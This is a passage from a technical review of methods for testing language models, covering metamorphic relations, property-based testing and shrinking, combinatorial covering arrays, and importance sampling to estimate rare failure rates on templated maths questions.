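Only the minimum functionality test needs a known answer. Renaming Nora and reordering her gifts are invariance tests. Doubling the quantities is a stricter test than an ordinary directional test because it specifies exactly how much the answer should change.

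In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe CheckList as a pioneer of this kind of testing. Their survey covers 93 studies published up to April 2026. Of these, 70 apply metamorphic testing to language models or systems built from them, and 34 use language models to help with metamorphic testing, for example by suggesting relations. Some do both.

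### What 560,000 tests found

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on 1,000 items from each of four labelled datasets. Simple programs made changes such as swapping characters or adding a sentence, while Hermes 2 made more complex ones such as paraphrases. Each of the about 560,000 tests compared a model's answers to a source input and at least one follow-up input.

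The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. The task made a larger difference:

| Task | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 12% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 17% |
| Rating how positive a text is | 25% |
| Naming the relationship between two people or things | 32% |

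Violation rates depended most on the relation, ranging from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from swapping two entities in a one-way relationship, which should reverse the answer. For example, if the model outputs "parent" for the first person's relationship to the second, it should output "child" after the swap.

Two relations had a violation rate of about 0%, but they were easy to satisfy. In one, a first sentence implies a second, which implies a third, and the model only has to avoid saying that the first and third contradict each other. The model answered the source question incorrectly in about 27% of the tests of these two relations.

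Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could check how often a relation held even though the model's answer was wrong. In the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the source answer was wrong in about 29% of tests, and the relation still held in roughly four-fifths of those. Across all the tasks, 11% of tests violated the relation even though the source answer was correct. In many of these, the model had probably failed on the follow-up, which had no label. Metamorphic tests can therefore find failures that the original labels miss, but they are a poor substitute for labels when labels are available.

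Many violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be genuine failures. Their sample weighted each combination of model, task and relation equally, so the percentage of genuine failures among all violations may differ.

The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the meaning too much or too little. One change turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which is no longer clearly the same question. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the outputs. It treated two texts as equivalent if their similarity was above a fixed threshold, so it could treat two differently worded answers as different even when both meant "unknown". Two different answers can also both be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and a successor of Charles I.

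A relation may be valid for one kind of output but not another. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should leave a "positive" label unchanged. But a stronger word could reasonably raise a numerical rating, as Cho and colleagues point out for a change from "great" to "superb".

Cho and colleagues also reran about 99,000 violations nine more times. Only 28% occurred in all ten runs, while 62% occurred in at least six. Rerunning can identify accidental failures, but it does not remove tests in which the question was changed badly. Among the violations checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change occurred every time, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. Keeping only the violations that occurred in all ten runs could therefore increase the share caused by bad changes.

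*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes the tool behind the experiment and reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. In one example, GPT-4o was given a passage saying that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and had to answer from that passage alone which features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", but after the tool added extra spaces it answered "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage doesn't say so. The tool could report the inconsistency without having the correct answer.

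Terragni recommends that developers choose five to ten relations that suit their system and track the violation rate when they change the model or prompt. This requires few resources and no labels. However, a difference in how a new model phrases its answers can change the number of false alarms, so developers would still need to read a sample of the violations before concluding that the model had become worse.

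These three models are old, so their violation rates are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The false alarms are more likely to remain a problem because many come from ambiguous language and faulty comparisons.

### Using models to write tests

Most papers that mention both property-based testing and language models use a model to write tests for ordinary software. These tests do not measure how well the model answers questions. If one fails, the fault may be in the software, the property or the generator.

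Naziri and colleagues studied two such systems on ten widely used programs, including databases and compilers, with Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash as the language models. They filed 180 bug reports from tests that one of the systems wrote. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had made independently. The programs' maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three, and had not yet responded to the rest. For 41% of the checks, the model did not need to know the correct output, because the check compared the program's output with that of another run or another implementation.

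A tester could use the same method to measure how well a model writes code. For example, the model might write a sorting function, and QuickCheck could run it on thousands of lists. The function normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same list, so shrinking works as it does for any other program. The tester would need to ask for many functions, though, because one function is little evidence of the model's failure rate.

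Zheng and colleagues describe several studies that apply metamorphic relations to model-written code. In one, researchers reword a programming request and check whether the model's new program behaves like its first one. In another, the researchers reword a question about a database and compare the results of the two queries the model writes. These relations test whether rewording a request affects the code, whereas the sorting test checks whether the code itself works.

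Direct uses of property-based testing on a model's own answers seem much less common. In a closely related approach, *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the rules stated in a prompt and generate inputs that test them. For example, if a prompt says that every answer must be one of five categories, any other answer is invalid, even if nobody knows which category is correct. In a trial on 22 prompts and four models, these tests led the models to produce more invalid outputs than tests from a simpler generator did.

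*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, to find the words that trigger the refusal. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) instead shrinks a prompt that works. The prompt contains examples of how to turn programming requests into logical expressions, and the study removes as much of these examples as possible without changing the model's output. Across six open-weight models, it removed an average of 65% of the characters. Neither study shrinks a reasoning question that a model answers wrongly, like the one in the egg example.

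### Shrinking when answers vary

Shrinking works best when an input either always fails or never does, which is rarely the case with language models. Zheng and colleagues note that a model's outputs can vary even when it always picks the most probable next word, because of differences in software and hardware.

Testers of concurrent programs, which do several things at once, had a similar problem because small differences in timing can change the result. Slides from Erlang Factory's *EUC2009 PULSE* (2009) explain that an input that fails only by chance does not shrink well to a simpler one. One solution is to repeat each test. jmid (2021), a developer of the testing tool QCheck, added an option for this and quoted an earlier study by Hughes and Bolinder, who ran each test 100 times while shrinking. They treated a simpler input as passing only if it passed every run.

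This works for concurrent programs because a correct program should never fail, so a single failure shows a fault. But a language model may occasionally fail even an easy question. If it fails on 1% of runs, 100 runs will include at least one failure 63% of the time. The shrinking tool would then often keep a simplification that had removed the real cause.

Comparing failure rates is better than running each simplified question once. Suppose the model fails 60% of the time when a tray holds 17 eggs and 5% of the time otherwise. With a single run, a simplified question that still contains the 17 will pass 40% of the time, and the tester will wrongly reject the simplification. The chance that the tester accepts ten good simplifications in a row is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

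Suppose the tester runs each question 20 times and keeps a simplification if at least eight runs fail. This rule keeps 98% of the simplifications that preserve the 17 and almost none of those that remove it. But trying 30 simplifications takes 600 runs. A simplification may also make the question easier. If reducing the number of trays lowers the failure rate from 60% to 30%, the rule will reject the change 77% of the time, even though the model still fails six times as often as with other capacities.

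Alfageeh and colleagues kept a shortened prompt only if it produced matching output twice, and labelled it "unresolved" if the second check failed. They then ran each final prompt ten more times. Four of the six models reproduced the expected output in all ten runs with the randomness setting at zero, but only three did at a higher setting. Two matching runs are evidently too few to show that a shortened prompt works reliably, and the same caution applies when a tester shortens a question that a model gets wrong.

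## Which combinations of parameter values need testing?

A sweep changes one slot while the others stay fixed, so it can miss a failure that needs particular values in two slots. Suppose a model fails the egg problem only when there are 19 trays and each holds 17 eggs. A tester starts from the original instance, with 7 trays of 12 eggs, and sweeps all six slots in turn. This takes 54 tests. One test has trays of 17 eggs and another has 19 trays, but no test has 19 trays of 17 eggs. The tests cover only 39 of the 400 combinations of capacity and tray count.

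Testing every instance would cover every combination of values, but each new slot multiplies the number of instances. The egg template has 108,000 instances, and adding a seventh slot with five versions of the prompt would raise that to 540,000. *Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of values for every pair or every set of three slots, without testing every instance.

### Covering every pair

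A *t-way combination* is a choice of values for $t$ slots. A capacity of 17 with 19 trays is a 2-way combination, or pair. The *t-way coverage* of a set of tests is

$$\frac{\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations that appear in the tests}}{\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations that can occur}}.$$

A *covering array* of strength $t$ is a set of tests whose $t$-way coverage is 1, meaning that every combination of values for any $t$ slots appears in at least one test.

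Covering arrays can be small because each test covers many combinations at once. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of a word processor with three text styles, three underline colours, and on–off settings for underlining, superscript and subscript. These make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. They contain 57 different pairs of values, and every test covers ten of them. The survey's array needs only nine tests (the last column is an alternative for later):

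| Test | Style | Underline | Colour | Superscript / subscript | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | regular | on | red | off / off | off / off |
| 2 | regular | on | blue | on / off | on / off |
| 3 | regular | off | green | off / on | off / on |
| 4 | italic | off | red | on / on | on / off |
| 5 | italic | off | blue | off / off | off / on |
| 6 | italic | on | green | on / off | off / off |
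| 7 | bold | on | red | on / on | off / on |
| 8 | bold | off | blue | on / on | off / off |
| 9 | bold | off | green | off / off | on / off |

At least nine tests are needed, because style and colour alone have nine combinations and each test contains only one. Starting with test 1 and varying one setting at a time would take eight tests but cover only 38 of the 57 pairs. The same nine rows work for any question template whose slots have these numbers of values.

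The number of tests grows slowly with the number of slots. For slots with two values each, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the largest number of slots whose pairs $N$ tests can cover:

$$k_{\max}(N) = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}.$$

Six tests cover all pairs for 10 slots, and ten tests do so for 126 slots.

The number of values in each slot matters much more. The egg template needs at least 400 tests, because capacity and tray count have 400 combinations. Those 400 tests, under 0.4% of the instances, are enough if the other values are chosen suitably. A random sample of 400 has a 37% chance of missing any particular combination of capacity and tray count. Covering every 3-way combination takes at least 4,000 tests.

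### When some combinations cannot occur

In the word processor, a character can't be both superscript and subscript, so tests 4, 7 and 8 are invalid. Dropping them would also leave 13 allowed pairs untested. Italic with red, for example, appears only in test 4. The alternative settings in the last column cover all 56 allowed pairs in nine valid tests.

Some repairs are harder. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest pairwise array for on–off slots is easy without constraints but NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Constraints can also combine to rule out further pairs. If bold text had to be superscript, and text could not be both superscript and subscript, then bold text could never be subscript, although neither rule mentions that pair. A program that did not detect that bold and subscript conflict would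 keep searching for a test that cannot exist.

Wu and colleagues describe several ways to handle constraints. A program can check each test as it builds the array, either against a list of forbidden combinations or with a constraint solver. Alternatively, the tester can merge the conflicting slots. In the sauté template, divisibility conditions link the peeling rate, batch size and total, so one slot could hold the 131 valid combinations of all three. Merging guarantees valid questions, but pairing each combination with each of the 16 cooking times takes at least 2,096 tests.

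### How many slots does a failure need?

Covering pairs is useful only if failures depend on few slots. The evidence that they do comes from ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions had to occur together to trigger known failures. For example, if a microwave fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the number is two.

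One study analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies. Of 342 reports on medical device recalls, 109 had enough detail to show how many conditions triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of those 109 faults, and the most complex needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs detected only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

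Kuhn and colleagues suggest covering 4-way to 6-way combinations when a system must be highly dependable. A program with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible tests, but about 20,000 could cover every 4-way combination. They limit the argument to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs have few distinct values or can be grouped into a few classes.

*Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, calls the data from six such studies "certainly not conclusive". The counts also come mostly from failures that people noticed and reported. A failure that needs eight conditions is rarer and harder to diagnose, so the data are less likely to include it.

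There is less reason to expect the same pattern in language models. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that occurs when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. A programmer can easily write a faulty condition with two variables like this. But a language model processes all the words of a prompt together, and its failure may depend on the exact question. None of the language-model studies below counts how many slots combine to cause a failure.

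Coverage is also useful only if the chosen slots affect the result. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 17% as the rotated images shared fewer feature pairs with the upright ones. Cody and colleagues use this result to dispute an earlier claim that coverage is unrelated to error. But in their first experiments, the relationship disappeared when they left out the one feature sensitive to rotation. Similarly, an array that covers every pair of names and numbers cannot reveal a failure caused by a prompt format that never changes.

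### Combinations that fail only sometimes

A covering array guarantees that a pair of parameter values appears in a test, but the model may pass that test even if the pair can make it fail. Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate for machine learning, because failures are not always repeatable. If a pair makes a model fail 30% of the time, a single test misses the failure 70% of the time. It takes nine independent runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

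Repeating the nine-test array nine times takes 81 runs, more than the 72 needed to run every instance once. Running all 72 would test each combination of style and colour in eight different instances, giving a 94% chance of seeing the failure, and would also cover every larger combination. In larger families, the tester can use several different covering arrays instead of repeating the same one. Each pair then appears with different values in the other slots, so the extra runs also cover more 3-way combinations.

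Accidental errors cause the opposite problem. If the model fails 3% of all instances by chance, 400 tests of the egg template will produce about 12 failures unrelated to any pair of values. Each failed instance contains 15 pairs, so the tester has to rerun it and change its values to find out which ones matter. A failure tied to a single value is easier to recognise, because each capacity appears in at least 20 of the 400 tests.

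### New versions of coding tasks

Researchers have applied combinatorial designs to text-only language models in a few small studies. *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design* (Bradbury and More, 2024) introduces *HumanEval_T*, which contains new versions of tasks from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The new versions are meant to reduce the effect of contamination, not to search for failures. One template is for a program that checks whether any two values in a list are closer than a threshold. The list may contain "numbers", "float values" or "measurements", and two other slots, one for the threshold and one for the values, have three possible terms each.

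This template has 27 possible versions, and it takes at least nine of them to include every pair of parameter values. Bradbury and More made five versions of each task, which can cover at most 15 of the 27 pairs. They did this for ten randomly chosen tasks and assembled the versions into five variants of the ten-task test. The table gives the average percentage of test cases that the models' programs passed, and shows two of the variants separately. The averages are calculated from the five variant scores because the paper prints two different averages for GPT-3.5.

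| Model | Original tasks | Average of five variants | Variant 2 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5 | 86.2 | 72.2 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.7 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 90.0 |

Bradbury and More consider the lower scores on the variants a sign of likely leakage, though they call their results inconclusive. The caution is justified, because one task out of ten is worth ten points. All four models also scored 11 to 19 points higher on variant 4 than on variant 2, and for three of them this gap was larger than the average drop from the original tasks. Some variants were probably harder or less clear than others, though they were meant to be interchangeable. If so, unclear wording could explain part of the drop that looks like leakage.

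*Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023) uses a covering design to replace words in a sentence with synonyms. The method assumes that the new sentences keep their meaning, an assumption that caused many false alarms in metamorphic tests. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues apply the approach to multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*.

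### Failures that a smaller set of tests misses

The most direct evidence on how much a reduced set of tests can miss comes from models that answer questions about images, not from text-only models. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four open-weight models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 questions that each included an image. They changed the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the text in five ways, such as adding typing errors, and applied each change at four strengths. This gave 20 altered images and 20 altered texts per question, which they tested separately and then in all 400 combinations.

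Passing tests of individual changes was weak evidence that a model could handle the changes together. Qwen2.5-VL passed the original question and all 40 single changes on 540 questions, but failed at least one combination on 28.7% of them. For Qwen3-VL, it was 25.8% of 658 such questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the text contained character errors, but answered "brown" with both changes.

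Wan and Wang then checked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combinations per question. For the covering arrays, they described each combination with four slots: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. The table gives the percentage of affected questions found:

| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
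|---|---|---|
| At random | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Combinations that most often broke the other three models | 80 | 80 |

If some pair of the four values always made a question fail, every covering array would find that failure. The arrays missed 47% and 43% of the affected questions on average, so at least those shares had no pair of values that reliably caused a failure. Randomness explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them.

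The number of slots involved in a failure depends on how the tester defines a slot, so this is weaker evidence than it looks against the premise that failures need few slots. Each combination of type and strength produced one particular altered text, and a typing error may matter because of the word it changes. If the 20 images are the values of one slot and the 20 texts are the values of another, each of these failures involves only two slots. But covering all pairs then takes all 400 tests, so the array doesn't reduce the number of tests.

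Starting with the strongest changes also missed some failures. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% failed on at least one other combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. The order learned from other models worked best, but it requires complete results from those models. Collecting them from scratch took more than 300,000 model calls, so the method mainly suits testers who already have results from earlier models.

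### Predicting the effect of combined changes

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses tests with one or two changes to predict a model's accuracy under three or four. With three kinds of change at six levels each, including "no change", there are 216 combinations. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. The tool runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the model's accuracy on the other 125.

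Suppose a model makes no errors on unchanged inputs and has accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes. If the changes act independently, its accuracy should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under the first two and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. If the measured accuracy under the first two differs clearly from 72%, those two changes interact. To allow for such interactions, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, on the results with up to two changes.

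The reported error in average accuracy over groups of combinations was less than 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer model runs. Four of the five tasks involved images. The fifth used RoBERTa, an older text-only language model, to decide whether two questions had the same meaning after changes such as typos and synonyms. RoBERTa chose between two labels, so this result is weak evidence about models that write out their answers.

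TestifAI predicts average accuracy, so it is unsuitable for finding rare failures like those in M3-Test. On questions that had passed each change individually, the two Qwen models failed only about 0.5% of the tests that combined changes. A prediction error of even one percentage point could hide all of those failures.

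## Where inside a template do rare failures occur, and how can their rate be measured?

A covering array tests every pair of values at least once, but one test is weak evidence about a pair that fails only occasionally, and the array doesn't give a failure rate. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used more computation to locate the failures, running three small models many times on nine templates with roughly 100,000 instances each. They then checked whether a tester could measure the same failure rates with far fewer instances.

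The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each instance had 16 stored answers from Qwen, 40 from gpt-oss and 32 from Gemini. Kim and colleagues simulated a new majority vote by drawing 4 to 24 of these answers at random, with repeats allowed. They counted a tie as a failure.

A larger vote makes failures much rarer on instances the model usually gets right, but not on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model gets one instance wrong on 10% of runs and another wrong on 60%, and that its wrong answers to each instance are always the same. Increasing the vote from four runs to 16 lowers the failure rate from 5% to 0.006% on the first instance but raises it from 82% to 86% on the second.

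Larger votes also change what the failure rate measures. On a question about sugar and water, Qwen's failure rate was 0.295% when each vote used four answers and 0.020% when it used 16. The second rate applies to a system that asks 16 times and takes the majority answer, so a user who asks once should expect more errors.

### Failures that share one value

In the study's three main cases, most failures had the same value in one slot:

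| Model | Question | Value most failures share | Share of failures | Share of instances with that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | teaspoons of sugar in a drink | 1 part water in the ratio | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | blue golf balls among a juggler's balls | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | fruit harvested in a year | field of 35 hectares or square yards | 81% | 11% |

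The errors behind these figures are quite different. In one sugar question, Katy uses teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15:1, for a total of 736 teaspoons and cups. The answer is 15/16 of 736, or 690. Qwen often converted the cups into teaspoons first, at 16 teaspoons to the cup, and answered 360. A US cup holds 48 teaspoons, so even the conversion was wrong. But the question oddly adds teaspoons to cups, which may have encouraged the mistake.

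The other two models made arithmetic mistakes. Gpt-oss calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini multiplied 35 by 43 and repeatedly got 1,495 instead of 1,505.

Gpt-oss also made some less common errors. It miscopied a whale's length of 1,920 feet as 192 feet. In a version of the egg problem with 57 eggs and seven tables that hold seven eggs each, it gave the remainder of 57 divided by 7, which is 1, instead of 8. In a question about dice, it rounded too early and answered 73.09 percentage points instead of 73. A more tolerant grading program would have accepted that answer.

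These responses show which step went wrong, but not why one value causes a failure when neighbouring values don't. Asking Gemini for 35 × 43 without the story would test whether the multiplication alone is enough to cause the failure.

### Measuring the concentration

Kim and colleagues measured concentration with the *total variation distance*. For a slot with $m$ equally likely values, let $p_j$ be the share of failures that have value $j$. The distance is

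$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|p_j - \frac{1}{m}\right|.$$

The distance is 0 when the failures are spread evenly and $1 - 1/m$ when they all have the same value. In the egg template, if 60% of failures had a capacity of 17 and the rest were spread evenly over the other 19 capacities, the distance would be 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

Kim and colleagues calculated the distance for every slot in 17 combinations of model and template. The most concentrated slot had a distance above 0.75 in 11 combinations. The lowest was 0.21, for Gemini on a question about popcorn. Only six of these 17 distances reach 0.9, although the paper says most do. Failures were spread roughly evenly across different names, drinks and places, so the concentration was mainly in the numbers.

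A small number of failures can look concentrated by chance. Qwen's failure rate of 0.020% on the sugar question means about 20 failed votes in one pass through the template's 101,250 instances. If 20 failures fell at random among the 50 values of one slot, the distance would average about 0.67. The highest distance for that template was 0.94, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But larger votes leave fewer failures, so the distance would tend to rise with the size of the vote even if the underlying concentration stayed the same.

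The clearest failure region is a single pair of values in the harvest template. When Gemini's votes used 24 answers, the distances for two of the template's slots were 0.983 and 0.889, the highest possible for slots with 60 and nine values. All the remaining failures therefore had the same field size and the same number of fruits per unit of area. The errors that Kim and colleagues print suggest these were 35 and 43. Only 150 of the template's 81,000 instances have both values.

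Because the distance covers one slot at a time, it can also miss a failure region completely. If a model failed only when the number of trays equalled the capacity of each tray, every capacity would have the same share of the failures. Both slots would have a distance of zero, even though all the failures came from 5% of the instances. The remainder mistake in the egg problem also depends on two slots, because it gives a wrong answer only when the leftover eggs could fill at least one tray.

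### What plain sampling costs

Running every instance is impossible in a large family, so testers usually draw a random sample. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the sample has $n$ independent instances, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A standard error of a tenth of the rate is a reasonable minimum for comparing models. It takes about $100/p$ instances, as Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on simulation, points out:

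| Failure rate | Instances for a standard error of a tenth of the rate | Model runs with votes of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 16 million |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 160 million |

A sample without any failures can give an upper bound on the failure rate $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent instances is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. After 1,000 correct answers and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 correct answers in a row.

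Qwen had no failures on the egg template when each vote combined 16 answers, and Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00053% on its failure rate at 99% confidence. That limit requires a million independent votes. But they had stored only 16 answers for each of 108,000 instances, enough for 108,000 independent votes, and resampling them adds no new evidence about the model. If the answers are independent, 108,000 votes give a limit of 0.0049%, about nine times as high.

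### Drawing suspect values more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by testing suspect instances more often and then correcting for the uneven selection. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of instance $z$ under the sampling distribution that the tester cares about, and let $Q(z)$ be its probability under a second distribution, the *proposal*. The tester draws $n$ instances from $Q$ and sets $f_i$ to 1 if the model fails instance $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

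$$\hat\mu = \frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n}{n}.$$

The *weight* $w_i$ is the instance's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. If the proposal $Q$ makes an instance ten times as likely as it is under $P$, each of its failures counts one-tenth as much. The estimate is therefore correct on average, provided the proposal can produce every instance that might fail.

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when a tray holds 17 eggs and never fails at the other 19 capacities. If all 20 capacities are equally likely, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. A tester who wants to see more failures could draw a capacity of 17 half the time instead of 5% of the time, and give each of those instances a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. In 1,000 draws, about 500 have a capacity of 17, and about 50 of those fail. The raw failure rate is 5%, but the weighted rate is 50 × 0.1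 / 1,000 = 0.5%, which matches the overall rate.

The weighted estimate is also much more precise. With plain sampling, the variance of one draw is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975. With the proposal, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.1^2 - 0.005^2 = 0.000475,$$

which is about 10.5 times smaller. A standard error of a tenth of the failure rate therefore takes 1,900 instances instead of 19,900.

If the tester drew only capacities of 17, the variance would be 22 times smaller than with plain sampling, but the tester would miss failures at other capacities. If the model always failed at 17, drawing only 17s would give zero variance, because every draw would add exactly 0.05. Language models rarely fail so consistently, but larger votes help because they push each instance's chance of failure towards 0 or 1.

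A bad proposal can be worse than plain sampling. Owen, for example, estimates how often a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Making all ten tasks four times as long in the proposal produced plenty of late projects, but the weights were so uneven that 10,000 simulations were worth about five equally weighted ones. A single simulation had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that control the finishing date instead reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200.

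The usual protection is a *defensive mixture*, proposed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995). The tester draws a fixed share of instances from the original distribution and the rest from the proposal. In the egg example, if the proposal set the capacity to 17 in 99.9% of draws, a failure at any other capacity would have a weight of 950. One such failure in 1,000 draws would raise the estimated failure rate by 95 percentage points. If 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

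### Learning which values to draw

A tester usually doesn't know in advance which values cause failures. The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal from the failures it has already found. Kim and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Start with a proposal that gives every value of each slot the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of instances from the proposal, take a majority vote on each, and keep the failures.
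3. Weight each failure by $P/Q$ to correct for the values that the current proposal favours.
4. For each slot, calculate the share of the weighted failures that have each value.
5. Move every probability in the proposal 10% of the way towards that share.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds. A round without failures leaves the proposal unchanged.
7. Mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution, then estimate the failure rate and its confidence interval from the weighted results.

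In the egg example, all the failures have a capacity of 17, so the probability of drawing 17 rises from 5% to 14.5% after one successful round, 23% after two and 67% after ten. Mixing in 10% of the original distribution reduces the last figure to 61%. The final proposal has about 13 times less variance than plain sampling, and slightly less than a proposal that draws 17 half the time.

The original version of the method also learned from samples that fell short of the rare event. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) estimates the probability, about 1.3 in 100,000, that the shortest route through a small network exceeds a certain length. The method first sets a lower target length, which only the longest 10% of routes in a batch reach, then raises it each round until it reaches the required length. It used five rounds of 1,000 samples and a final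 100,000 to get a relative error of 3%, while plain sampling took 100 million samples.

This works because a route can fall just short of the required length. In Kim and colleagues' version, a vote is either right or wrong, so the method has nothing to adjust to until it finds a failure. At a failure rate of 0.001%, ten rounds of 1,000 instances would have a 90% chance of finding none. Kim and colleagues did not use the number of wrong answers within each vote, which could provide a more gradual signal, since an instance with six wrong answers out of 16 is closer to failure than one with none.

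The method can also find one failure region and miss another. Owen demonstrates this with an example in which the rare event is that at least one of two random numbers is very large. The proposal moved towards large values of only one number, and the estimate was about half the true probability. The same could happen in the egg template if capacities of 13 and 17 both caused failures but the early rounds found only those at 17. A defensive mixture would still produce some 13s, so the estimate would be right on average, but many individual tests could give too low a rate and too narrow a confidence interval.

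### From no saving to 156 times

Kim and colleagues define the saving as the number of votes that plain sampling takes, divided by the number that the learned proposal takes to get an equally narrow confidence interval. The second number includes the votes used for learning. These results use votes of 16, or 24 for gpt-oss, and a defensive share of 10%:

| Model | Question | Failure rate | Highest TV distance | Saving |
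|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | fruit harvest | 0.095% | 0.97 | 156.2 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | fruit harvest | 0.308% | 0.88 | 17.1 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | sugar and water | 0.020% | 0.94 | 6.9 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | blue golf balls | 0.034% | 0.90 | 4.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | dice | 7.21% | 0.54 | 1.9 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | popcorn | 4.47% | 0.34 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | popcorn | 2.59% | 0.22 | none |

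Across all the settings tested, the saving ranged from a factor of 0.95, a slight loss, to a factor of 156. The highest figure comes from the harvest template, where nearly all of Gemini's failures were in a cell that makes up one instance in 540. No other combination of model, template and vote size had a saving above a factor of 17.1. The median saving for the 17 combinations of model and template with failures at these vote sizes was a factor of 4.6.

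On the popcorn question, the failures were spread over many values, so no value was worth drawing much more often than the others. The learned proposal stayed close to the original distribution and gave little or no saving. Such failures also tended to be more common, which makes plain sampling cheaper. (Kim and colleagues describe all the error rates as well below 1%, but several were not, including Qwen's 7.21% on the dice question.)

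The measured rates separated models that would score the same on an ordinary benchmark. With votes of 16, the failure rate on a question about a whale or other sea animal was 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. The ranking was different on the egg template, where gpt-oss failed 0.161% of votes of 16, Qwen failed none, and Gemini had no failures even with votes of eight.

### Why the savings may be smaller in practice

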